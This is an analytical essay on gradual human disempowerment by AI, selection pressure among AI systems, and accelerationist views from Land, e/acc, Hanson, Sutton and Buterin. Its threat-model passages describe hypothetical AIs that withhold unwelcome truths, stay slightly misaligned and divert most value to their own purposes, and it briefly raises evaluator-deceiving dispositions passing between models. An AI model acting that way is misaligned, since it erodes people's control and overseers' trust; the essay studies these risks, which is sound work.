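*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal framework that clearly defines it, and that people might lose control before anyone detects the loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates prosperity from influence and proposes a scale of human agency from 0 to 1. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and every realistic means of recovering it. This definition is sensible, but under it nobody could confirm permanent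 disempowerment until it was too late to prevent it.

In *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how anyone knows that civilisation still serves human flourishing, and suggested that the decline may have begun long before AI. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that present institutions serve people fairly well, but a later decline would be hard to prove without a measure of how well they do so now.

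### Would aligned AIs warn their users?

Christiano and Shulman had told Critch that well-aligned AIs would warn their owners of a disaster and help them avoid it. A commenter raised the same objection in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that people would ask their AIs where a form of government was leading and choose another if the answer was total loss of human control. One of the paper's authors called this an obvious objection that the paper had not directly addressed.

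Another reply in defence of "Gradual Disempowerment" was that the outcome depends on how much people must give up to cooperate. If it is little, they may be fine, and if it is a lot, they may see a bad outcome coming and still fail to prevent it. Duvenaud cited the First World War to 80,000 Hours as an example, since many people could see it coming and nobody managed to stop it. He also mentioned video makers who know that their clickbait is worthless but lose viewers if they make anything better. Giving each of them an aligned AI would not change what the audience clicks on.

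People may also ignore good advice, and an AI that follows its user's wishes may withhold bad news the user doesn't want to hear. A commenter in the *Gradual Disempowerment* thread imagined that half of the relevant decision-makers let their AIs negotiate a treaty to keep AI under human oversight, while the other half think the idea is stupid, so the race to cut oversight continues.

The authors add that institutions, not individuals, develop and deploy most AIs. One of them imagined asking an AI how to escape gradual disempowerment. The AI politely replied that the government needs massive reform, but said it wasn't allowed to help destabilise the government and offered mental health advice instead. Duvenaud likewise doubted that governments would let citizens use AIs that could organise a really effective protest.

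Warnings would also not remove the temptation to gamble. Another co-author imagined an AI that could build a successor with a 90% chance of being aligned. The AI told its owner that this successor would let the owner beat the competition. If the risks were independent, an owner who accepted ten such offers would have only a 35% chance that every successor was aligned.

These replies show how warnings could fail, but not that they would. Duvenaud himself called aligned AIs the biggest reason for hope, and said it was unclear whether better advice or stronger competition would win in the long run. A commenter in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* argued that AIs with the right kind of corrigibility, meaning that they help people correct them, would solve the problem. This would work only if the AIs accepted correction from people beyond a few officials and executives.

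### Would owners and officials keep control?

The most detailed criticism is *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum. It accepts that human wages may disappear but argues that people will still own capital. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If AIs do earn wages, competition among copies may push their pay down to subsistence, as Hanson predicted for emulations. If their pay stays high, governments can tax it and give the money to people.

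By this reasoning, economic power would become extremely concentrated, but some people would still hold it, and the heads of states and large AI companies would keep their formal power. The notes find no convincing explanation of how such people could lose control if their AIs told them the truth. Their guess is that alignment succeeding and everyone still being disempowered is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

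Legal ownership may not amount to control. In the LessWrong thread, one participant said they had very little idea what their own shares were doing, and thought many chief executives did not understand most of what their companies did. Their critic answered that shareholders still collect the profits and can spend them as they like. This is a good point about income, but it does not show that owners decide what the economy builds.

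Ownership also has to last. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* suggests that governments give everyone a sum to invest and let them spend only the interest. But people who spent all the interest would still have the same sum when the economy was ten times larger, so their share would be a tenth of what it was. To keep their share, they would have to reinvest nearly all the interest.

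Owners also depend on courts and governments to respect their claims. In the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*, Duvenaud discussed how property rights could erode. He had suggested to 80,000 Hours that people who claimed a large share of GDP for humans might be accused of prejudice against a flourishing society of AIs.

The critic's defences depend on one another. People keep their influence over culture because they have money to spend, which comes from owning capital or, if AIs come to earn high wages, from governments taxing those wages. If governments stopped protecting people's property and taxing AIs, people could lose both their money and their influence over culture. The critic concedes in the notes that very anti-human cultures could evolve if people had already lost their wealth and legal protection. This supports the paper's point about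 mutual reinforcement, but does not show what would make governments fail in the first place.

A participant in the thread put the probability of something like gradual disempowerment, or extreme concentration of power with the loss of democracy, at about 40%. This estimate combines two outcomes that the notes separate, so it does not contradict them. The two would feel much the same to somebody with no capital and no effective vote. But it matters whether any people remain in charge, because a ruling group can change its mind or be overthrown.

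### Is the pressure strong enough?

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* questions whether competition would overcome aligned AI, human wealth and formal power combined, since only a few states and companies lead in AI, they deal with one another repeatedly, and governments can regulate companies. A critic on LessWrong wanted a simple story in which every step was plausible and power ended up with AIs rather than shareholders or dictators. He could not see what would stop a politician from winning votes by promising food instead of gold statues of AI gods.

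The notes then construct such a story, in which about 20 companies and several geopolitical blocs compete. Their AIs do not seek power but are slightly misaligned, and anyone who wants to keep up has to use them. People adopt ideologies that excuse this, such as the view that AIs deserve to inherit the future. Companies stop offering AIs that are truthful about awkward subjects, because those AIs make them look bad. In the end, AIs return a tiny amount of value to their users and divert more than 99% to their own purposes. The critic found the story more convincing than expected, but still unlikely. One reason was that radical cultural change often happens as older generations die, and people might by then live very long lives.

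A co-author in the *Gradual Disempowerment* thread offered a model with two groups. One tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible, provided that its people are sure to stay in charge. The other gives the same instruction without that condition. The co-author predicted that the second group would win and that its people would no longer be in power. The commenter who had raised the objection about warnings thought the whole dispute might depend on whether staying in charge sets a group back once or continually.

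Arithmetic supports this diagnosis. If two groups start equal and the careful one gives up a tenth of its resources once, it ends up with 47% of the total. If instead its growth factor is a tenth lower in every period, it has about 0.5% after 50 periods. This is a selection argument, with groups as the unit. The authors expect a repeated cost, because people would have to check each new generation of AI and good checks would stay expensive. The notes predict a temporary one, since millions of AIs working much faster than people might solve alignment within years. Nobody has measured the cost for real organisations, so the strength of the argument is unknown.

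Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, raises a sociological objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. They show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people organise, resist and change their minds about technology. He borrows a metaphor in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. He expects the prospect of advanced AI to cause a major social upheaval, perhaps before the technology itself arrives.

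This is a fair criticism of the paper's emphasis, though the paper does discuss protest and revolution. It argues that AI may let governments predict and suppress unrest. Timing therefore matters a lot, because resistance is far more likely to work while governments still need workers and human police.

### Proposed remedies

Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring human influence and placing limits on AI, such as human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AIs owning assets, and taxes on AI revenue to support people. They also propose strengthening human influence through faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI delegates that argue for their users' interests, and better forecasting. Finally, they call for research on "ecosystem alignment", which means aligning whole systems of people and machines.

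Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI influence mainly as stopgaps. The more a rule costs, the more companies gain by evading it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind countries that don't. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Bostrom had faced the same problem with taxes that protect valued ways of life, and had proposed a singleton, a single decision-making authority at the global level. Kulveit and colleagues propose international coordination but do not say who would enforce it.

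*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* also objects to the aim, because handing decisions to well-aligned AIs that are more competent than people could be a great improvement, and refusing could be a grave mistake. It favors leaving most of the work until later, since a gradual problem gives people time to study it and capable AIs to help. That is reasonable if people keep the power to act on what they learn. *Position* argues for taxing AI use early, because a government that already depends on revenue from AI will have less reason to share it.

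## Why have some writers welcomed selection in favour of machines?

Kulveit and colleagues want people to keep their influence, and their critics mostly doubt that people will lose it. Some other writers predict that competition will favour machines, and they welcome this outcome or at least see no reason to fight it. People often predict things they deplore, so each of these positions needs a further premise to explain why the predicted outcome is good or acceptable.

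### Nick Land and the intelligence of capital

In the spring of 1994 the philosopher Nick Land, who taught at the University of Warwick, gave a talk called "Meltdown" to an audience of academics, artists and hackers. He already had a cult following for his anti-humanism and wild predictions about technology, according to RealClearBooks' *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026). D’Ancona, in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, quotes the best known of these predictions, also from 1994: "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

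Land's main idea is that capital is a kind of artificial intelligence. Firms put their profits into machines and software, which raise profits and pay for better machines. Nobody directs this process as a whole, yet it produces solutions that no participant could have found. In *Machinic Desire* (1993), Land described the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an intelligence that has to build itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity. In "Teleoplexy" (2014), he coined the title word for a process with a direction that nobody gave it. Non's *Nick Land`s Teleoplexia and Capital* also interprets acceleration, in Land's sense, as an artificial intelligence already present in the workings of capital.

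The theory is a selection argument because Land sees capital as many competing capitals. 421's *Nick Land* quotes his remark that capital is "essentially capitals, at war". Any business that slows down to let society adjust falls behind its competitors, as in Alexander's multipolar traps. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land compared the situation to brake failure. He thought society's ability to make decisions was collapsing just as events sped up, so doing anything would take too long.

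Land celebrates selection in favour of machines, but not because it will benefit anybody. His reasoning seems to be that no standard of value exists outside the process, so human objections to it carry no weight. Alex Williams observed in e-flux in 2013 that Land's scheme can discard human beings as "mere drag" and rejects politics as sentimental. Reza Negarestani, a philosopher who defends a different kind of inhumanism, replied to Land in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025). He objected that a position can make itself immune to reasons. This is a serious problem for Land, because if no reason can count against the process, none can support it either.

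*The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a scholarly article on Land's concept of capital, makes a different criticism. It accepts that Land describes real tendencies in capitalism, but finds contradictions that cast doubt on capital's supposed break with human subjectivity. One difficulty is that profit is currently a legal claim that courts enforce for some human owner, so capital cannot do without people until something else enforces its claims.

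### Land's case against orthogonality

The orthogonality thesis is the name for one of Bostrom's premises about superintelligence, that any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Land rejected it in a blog post called "Against Orthogonality". As Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, explains, he started from another of those premises, that agents with different goals have some drives in common. The argument can be set out in four steps:

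1. Any capable agent will seek survival, resources and greater intelligence as means to its goal.
2. An agent that seeks these things for their own sake spends nothing on other goals.
3. In a competition, it will outgrow agents that do.
4. The minds that prevail will therefore value their own growing intelligence, so their goals are not arbitrary.

Land calls the winning disposition the "Will-to-Think", the drive to reflect on and improve oneself, including one's values. He considers the alternative intentional stupidity. In a LessWrong review of his book *Xenosystems*, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute grants that this argument defeats loose versions of orthogonality, which assume that intelligence should serve the values humans already have.

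Land's argument is about which minds win, so it does not refute the strict version, which is only about which minds are possible. Step 3, and so Land's conclusion, holds only if the competition never ends or if caring about something else is a continuing disadvantage. As in the dispute over gradual disempowerment, a one-time loss matters far less than one that recurs in every period, and an agent that invests everything and postpones its other goals until the competition is over loses nothing. If Land is right, people have more reason to worry, because the surviving minds would have no interest in them.

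Land has not softened his forecast. The version of the 2026 profile that Kritik Bakış reprinted in March begins with his belief that digital superintelligence will kill us all, and adds that his followers in San Francisco want to bring about an AI takeover as fast as possible. QOSHE's *The no-human future* (2026) distinguishes Land from such followers, who treat accelerationism as a weapon for their own purposes. Their approach conflicts with Land's theory, which holds that nobody can use capital as a tool for long.

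### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement in favour of faster technological progress. Its name parodies effective altruism, whose members had paid for much of the research on AI risk. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, July 2022) gave the movement a theoretical basis. "Beff Jezos" is the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon.

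Jezos and bayeslord start from the physicist Jeremy England's proposal that matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that absorb this energy and release it as heat, which he calls dissipative adaptation. They infer that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more energy and turns it into entropy. They treat evolution as a special case of this adaptation, and intelligence as a faster form of it. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and so see capitalism as a form of intelligence, as Land had suggested. They conclude that people should speed the process up and follow the "will of the universe".

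Beff writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". He counts himself among the movement's post-humanists, who believe that consciousness must move into machines to spread to the stars. He compares the opposite view to the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth.

### Does the physics support it?

England's theory compares the possible outcomes of a driven system. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, considered a system that starts in one state and may end up in state A or state B. Their result can be written as

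ln(P_A / P_B) = Δ ln Ω + ln(R_A / R_B) + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

The symbols have these meanings:

- P is the probability of reaching each state in a given time.
- Ω measures how many microscopic arrangements belong to the state, and so how disordered it can be.
- R is the probability of going back to the start along the same kind of path in the same time. A high value means that no large barriers stand in the way, in either direction.
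- Ψ is the average heat released on the way to the state, divided by temperature.
- Φ is a correction that grows as the amount of heat released becomes less predictable.
- Δ is the value for A minus the value for B.

E/acc relies on Ψ alone. Suppose that A releases 10 units more heat than B on average, but that Φ is 8 units higher for A and its path back is less likely by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. The right-hand side is then 10 − 8 − 5 = −3, so A is about 20 times less likely than B despite releasing more heat. Perunov and colleagues write that maximising average dissipation is "not predicted" to give a likely outcome. They add that their argument does not refer to self-replication or natural selection, so it cannot by itself explain why replicators should win.

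Other physicists have found more direct counterexamples. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial" and cites a simulation England himself worked on, in which a chemical system that absorbed more work moved into states that were worse at absorbing it. Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, modelled kinesin, a protein that pulls cargo through cells. As they raised the concentration of its fuel from 1 to 10 millimolar, dissipation kept rising, but efficiency peaked at about 3.5 millimolar and then fell. Their model of a daily biological clock also kept time best at an intermediate rate of dissipation.

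England's equation can't be extended from a driven system to the whole universe, because it assumes an outside force that supplies energy and, as far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe does so. In *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on LessWrong, a critic who accepts England's derivation makes this point and then tests the theory on planets. The Earth turns sunlight into heat whether or not anything lives on it. Mercury, which is smaller but closer to the Sun, receives and releases roughly as much solar energy as the Earth and has no life. The critic also argues that throwing a bacterial colony's food into a black hole of the size that stars leave behind creates far more entropy than letting the bacteria eat it. If the universe's aim were to maximise entropy, throwing civilisation into a black hole would therefore serve that aim better than preserving it.

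The same critic questions the logic of the appeal to nature. If people can choose between speeding AI up and slowing it down, the universe's supposed preference cannot be very strong. If they have no more choice than someone falling out of an aeroplane has about obeying gravity, they need no movement to persuade them.

### From fitness to worth

Even if the physics were right, it would show only what is likely to spread. Bostrom's point that a plague is not worthier for being fitter also applies here. A reader of the 2022 notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a patient's cancer because her body's nitrogen will nourish younger organisms.

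Jezos and bayeslord also appeal to the geneticist Ronald Fisher's theorem. In their version, average fitness grows in proportion to the variance in fitness. They conclude that societies should keep as much variety as possible and that regulation slows progress by suppressing it. Suppose half of all firms multiply by 1.5 each period and half keep their numbers. One round of selection raises average fitness from 1.25 to 1.3. The increase is the same whether the faster firms cure diseases or have replaced their staff with machines that feel nothing. Selection also uses up variety, as Yudkowsky told Metzger, so leaving markets alone need not preserve it.

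In a brief reply to critics, they write that nobody need worry about "zombie" intelligence, meaning intelligence without consciousness, because it would be at an evolutionary disadvantage to conscious minds. Their argument depends on this premise, which would mean that whatever won also had value. They offer no evidence for it, and Bostrom's story of the Mindless Outsourcers describes how the reverse could happen. A sympathetic commenter under *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* identified a second premise, that markets inherently align AI with human interests. The commenter thought it unfair to accuse Jezos of accepting a murderous AI, since he believes that a world with less consciousness would be worth less. That is fair to his intentions, but the argument still depends on both premises.

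The movement has also become a business. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a friendly account, reports that Verdon's company, Extropic, raised $14.1 million to build computers that use the physics of systems out of equilibrium. In October 2025 Extropic showed prototype hardware. The company's success or failure would not be evidence for or against the idea that the universe has a will.

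### Andreessen keeps people in charge

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is often grouped with e/acc. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" and endorses accelerationism by name. But he reverses Land's conclusion and does not predict that machines will succeed humans. He writes that the machine "serves us" and insists that people will always be the masters of technology. He expects selection to act on ideas and products, with the best ones winning, and hopes the human population will grow to 50 billion or more.

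In the manifesto, Andreessen argues that the market links growth to human welfare because sellers must please buyers or go out of business. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the value it creates. Like other appeals to the past two centuries, these arguments depend on people still having something to sell. Andreessen relies here on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by trading with others, which he says guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology.

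The principle of comparative advantage guarantees a job but not a living wage. Suppose an AI costs $1 an hour to run and can write 100 reports or do 20 inspections an hour, while a person can do one of either. If there are plenty of such AIs, competition brings the price of an inspection down to 5 cents. A person then does best to specialise in inspections and earns 5 cents an hour. That buys five reports, which is more than the person could write, but it does not buy a meal unless machines have made food equally cheap. Copying workers leads to the same result in Hanson's em economy. Andreessen also rejects a universal basic income, which he thinks would turn people into "zoo animals", so his manifesto offers no protection to people whose wages fall this far unless they own capital or qualify for the welfare programmes he says markets can pay for.

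He has not withdrawn any of this. His firm posted Horowitz and Andreessen's 2023 discussion of the manifesto again on 1 January 2026.

### Hanson on descendants

Robin Hanson argued in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023) that much fear of AI is really fear of the future. He expects that, over enough generations, competition and cultural change will give even biological descendants values that would disturb people alive today, just as people's present values would have disturbed their ancestors. He thinks only a very strong world government could prevent this, and he considers such a government more dangerous than the change. He calls AIs that grow out of human culture "mind children", a phrase from the roboticist Hans Moravec, and thinks they deserve roughly the tolerance that people would extend to strange descendants of their own.

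The argument depends on the premise that machines are humanity's descendants. This premise has some force, since language models learn from human writing and inherit a good deal from it. But inheritance comes in degrees, and people can affect how much machines inherit. In terms of Price's equation, developers influence the transmission term when they decide what a system learns and which of its traits to keep. The argument therefore gives people as much reason to influence how far their descendants differ from them as to tolerate the differences.

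The comparison with ancestors also leaves out speed. Earlier generations mostly died of old age before their successors' values prevailed, but a rapid transition could dispossess people who are still alive. Hanson answers that property rights and law would protect them, as he argued about emulations. The strength of that answer depends on how long AIs would have reason to respect such rights.

Since 2024 he has written a great deal about "cultural drift", the danger that a single global culture faces too little selection and slides into habits that do not sustain it. His main example is falling birth rates. He accepts the results of strong selection, but he also fears weak selection.

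### Sutton's argument for succession

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons why succession to AI, or to people whom AI has augmented, is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
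2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Step 1 is that no singleton exists, so Sutton's prediction has the same structure as Bostrom's 2004 warning, but Sutton wants step 1 to stay true. BTA's *2024 Turing Award Winner Sutton* (2025) reports his view that dystopia follows whenever one entity gains dominant control. Step 4 is the weakest. Sutton himself told Patel that most people have no influence over nuclear weapons or states, and that those who do are not generally the most intelligent. Intelligence probably helps in gaining power, but laws, armies and ownership also determine who holds it.

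Sutton then gave separate reasons for welcoming the result. He argued that understanding the mind is an ancient human ambition, so achieving it would be a triumph. He also sees AI as the latest of four great stages of the universe, after stars, planets and life. Unlike living things, which replicate without understanding how they work, designed minds can understand and redesign themselves, and may not replicate at all. The succession he describes is therefore less Darwinian than Land's or e/acc's, since it requires only that power pass to the more capable. He added that people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified.

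Patel accepted all four steps of Sutton's argument but disputed his welcoming attitude. He pointed out that the Nazis were human too, so counting AIs as part of the human family does not make it safe to hand them power. When Sutton said he was open to change because the world is in a pretty bad state, Patel answered that a Russian who disliked the tsar should still have asked what kind of revolution was coming. He suggested treating AIs as parents treat children, teaching them honesty and integrity without planning their careers.

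Sutton doubted that people agree on universal values, but he accepted part of the comparison and added that change should be voluntary. This condition is hard to reconcile with his prediction. If succession is inevitable because nobody can coordinate to stop it, it will happen without the consent of the people who object. Making their consent count would require something like the coordination he distrusts.

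Sutton has kept to this position. In a 2025 speech covered in BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he recommended "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines with different goals trade to their mutual benefit. In *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, on 10 February 2026, he said that AI is the next big step in the universe's development and that people should embrace it with courage and pride.

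### Buterin's defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Andreessen and e/acc in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He agreed that most technology has been very good for people and that slowing it does great harm. But he thought AI was fundamentally different because it could become a new dominant species, and he argued that profit alone would not steer technology in a good direction.

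His alternative is "d/acc", or defensive accelerationism, though he says the d can also stand for decentralised or democratic. He proposed speeding up work on technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as air filters and vaccines against pandemics, secure software, and tools that help people check claims. He reasoned that where defence is easy, as in the mountains of Switzerland, communities can live as they like without a strong central power to protect them.

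In evolutionary terms, Buterin wants to change the fitness function without creating a singleton. If conquest and theft no longer succeed, selection stops favouring those who are good at them. This would help against the aggressors who worried Bostrom, but much less against a rival that wins by making cheaper goods, because defensive technology such as air filters cannot stop a firm from losing customers. Buterin recognised that humans might still fall behind and suggested linking human minds more closely with computers, so that people take part in the growth of intelligence.

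In a January 2025 follow-up, he considered what to do if defence was not ready in time. He suggested making developers and users legally liable for harm and, if that was not enough, equipping large AI computers with chips that would need weekly approval from several international bodies to keep running. This would let the world cut its computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. The proposal falls far short of a world government, but it still needs an authority that covers every major producer of AI.

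### Where the two sides agree

Except for Andreessen, these writers largely share the forecast of Hendrycks and Critch. They expect machines to become more capable than people and competition to reward those who rely on them, and they think no existing institution can stop this. Land's forecast is even darker than Hendrycks's. Because the writers draw on the same observations about markets and evolution, their agreement does not independently confirm the forecast, but it does make the forecast harder to dismiss as something only opponents of technology believe.

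Their advice differs because of how they value what would replace people and how they judge the alternatives. Land recognises no standard other than selection, Jezos expects the winners to be conscious, Hanson counts them as descendants, and Sutton thinks a world under one authority would be worse. Of these views, only Jezos's could be refuted by discovering which minds competition favours. No result in evolutionary theory could refute the others, or the opposing conviction that people alive now have a claim to the future that they cannot lose to any competitor.

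## Why did selection arguments regain standing after 2022, and do their conditions hold?

Writers who welcome competition among machines and those who fear it both expect it to last a long time and involve many competitors. For decades nobody could check this. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, AI systems have competed for customers in a large industry, and researchers have begun to measure this competition.

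### Four possible causes of the revival

Four developments may have made selection arguments more credible. AI improved through many public releases rather than in one great leap. Several laboratories had models of nearly equal ability. Some developers published their models' weights, so anyone could copy them. Firms also raced one another in public. Nobody has surveyed the writers about why they changed their minds, so we have to rely on dates, which can rule out a cause but cannot prove one.

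The best record of the first development comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. It was 142.7 in December 2024 with OpenAI's o1, 144.6 in March 2025 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 147.1 in April with OpenAI's o3. These are the kind of steps Christiano expected in 2018. They do not rule out a later jump, and a straight line on this index could be a steepening curve on another scale.

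Near-equality came only in early 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model had led for as long, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks, and the second-longest, by o1, was just over three months.

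Some of the 17 changes may be noise, because at 14 points a year the frontier moves about 1.9 points in seven weeks, which is roughly the uncertainty in a single score. Epoch's 90% intervals for o1 (140.9 to 143.7) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (142.6 to 147.3), for example, overlap. Other changes may be one company beating its own record, since OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro both appear in Epoch's table of records. But if it is hard to tell who is ahead, the leaders must be close together.

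Developers who publish their weights have also come closer to the frontier. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, found that Meta's Llama 3 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable open reasoning model only four months after OpenAI introduced its first, o1-preview, in September 2024, though DeepSeek did not fully catch up. Epoch AI first estimated that open models lagged by three months on average. Its later estimate, for the period since January 2026, is four months, or 8 points.

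The true lag may be longer. On the trend of 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would take nearly seven months to close. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that tests may overstate the gap, because some of the services that run open models for testers may run them badly.

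| Development | When it became visible | Could it explain Hendrycks's paper of spring 2023? | Could it explain *Gradual Disempowerment*, of January 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady public releases | By 2023 | Partly | Yes |
| Near-equal leaders | From February 2024 | No | Yes |
| Open models close to the frontier | Mid-2024 to early 2025 | No | Hardly, because DeepSeek's model appeared in the same month |
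| Public racing | From late 2022 | Yes | Yes |

Hendrycks published just as one model began a year in the lead, so he cannot have been reacting to near-equality. Of the four developments, only the public race clearly came early enough to influence him, since Microsoft had put a chatbot into its search engine within months of ChatGPT. Critch's story of the Production Web (2021) and Alexander's essay on Moloch (2014) predate all four. The industry therefore probably gave these arguments an audience, but it did not supply them. The race made competition look urgent in 2023, and the short leads that followed weakened the main reason for ignoring competition, which was the expectation that one project would leave the rest behind.

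Selection arguments now have a larger audience, but whether selection is acting on AI still depends on the conditions that Lewontin and his successors laid down.

### Variation and inheritance in two million models

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, looked for variation and inheritance among models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. They collected records of 1.86 million models and built family trees from the parent models that developers had declared. A developer can make a child by training an existing model further for some purpose (fine-tuning), compressing it to run on cheaper hardware, or attaching a small extra component.

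One family of 147 models descends from a model in IBM's Granite series and spans five generations. The IBM model has 18 children. Thirteen are compressed versions, and only two, both fine-tuned, have children of their own. Elsewhere on the site, some lines are nearly 40 generations deep, about ten times the number over which Yudkowsky thought selection could accumulate among firms.

The study treats the records attached to each model as its DNA. These list the model's licence, languages and task, and most models also have a "model card" that explains their uses and risks. Models in the same family have more in common than models picked at random, so there is a kind of inheritance. But siblings resemble each other more than they resemble their parent, which random mutation would not produce.

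Suppose a model has ten traits with two possible values each, and each child has a 20% chance of changing each trait independently. A child then agrees with its parent on 80% of traits on average, while two siblings agree on only 68%, because they rarely change the same ones. If every child instead changes the same two traits, siblings agree on all ten and still differ from their parent on two. The family trees on Hugging Face look more like the second case, and biologists would call the mutation there fast and directed.

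The direction of change is clearest in licences. A child model's licence differed from its parent's in 15% of about 320,000 cases, and 84% of these changes fit a single ordering, broadly from restrictive to permissive. Some changes may break the terms of the parent's licence. If a line changed licence at this rate in every generation and never changed back, only one line in five would keep the original after ten generations. Models also tend to lose languages until they support only English, and a child's model card is on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of the derived models have cards with phrases such as "automatically generated".

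Laufer and colleagues suggest that these drifts are responses to pressure from the market or from developers' habits. They may be right, but a drift between parent and child belongs to the transmission term of Price's equation, and it could occur across the whole population even if every model had the same number of children. Showing selection would require evidence that models with permissive licences or short cards have more descendants than others, and the study measures how traits change along a lineage. The shrinking model cards are a good example of something useful disappearing because it takes effort, but the most likely cause is software that fills in a template, and nobody has shown that poorly documented models spread faster.

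A more basic limit is that a licence is a label that a developer types in, and the study did not examine the models' weights or test their behaviour. The study is good evidence that AI models have ancestry, variation and many generations, but it cannot show whether a disposition such as deceiving evaluators passes from a parent model to a child model. It also leaves out the most capable models, whose makers do not publish their weights or ancestry.

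### AI that helps to build its successor

Traits may also be starting to be inherited through the code that models write for the companies that make them. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people at the company wrote the code themselves until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a newsletter article on Anthropic's figures, puts Claude's share of the company's code at 80%, up from less than 5% before Anthropic released its coding agent.

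Code is only part of research. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily use of coding agents cost almost nothing in February 2026, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August.

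This matters for selection because Harris's model depends on what a program proposes as its successor. If an AI writes the training code and chooses the data for the next model, it could pass on some of its traits even if the two models share no weights. The companies' self-reported figures measure how much work AI does, but not whether any trait is passed on this way. People also still set the direction of the work. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" and is not good enough to measure or forecast the trend.

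### Selection by users

The remaining condition is that some types do better than others because of their traits. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Many users complained, often because they missed the older model's manner, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

This closely resembles Hendrycks's example of users who protest at an AI's deletion. GPT-5 was more capable by most measures, but the older GPT-4o's pleasing manner was enough to keep it running against its maker's plan. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o tried to bring this about, and Hendrycks's definition does not require that it did.

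The case is weaker as evidence of evolution. One model stayed in service longer, which is a single round of sorting, and its manner would become more common only if developers gave it to later models. Complaints show how strongly some people feel, and a small group may have made most of them. The decision also remained OpenAI's. It had not published the weights, so users could not have kept the model running themselves, as they could have with an open model.

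The models that people use most are not necessarily the ones that developers build on most. On Hugging Face, the most downloaded model is a classifier that detects explicit images, but the model with the most children, meaning models adapted directly from it, is FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. Developers build on models that are easy to adapt, while many customers want a finished tool that they never change. Anyone who argues that "the market" selects for some trait therefore has to specify whose choices they mean.

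### Does competition stop companies from pausing?

Selection arguments also require pressure strong enough to put those who show restraint at a disadvantage, and Epoch's figures suggest that some exists. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a home computer trail the frontier by a year or less. A company that stopped improving its models would therefore soon be selling something people could run themselves, so companies have to keep developing.

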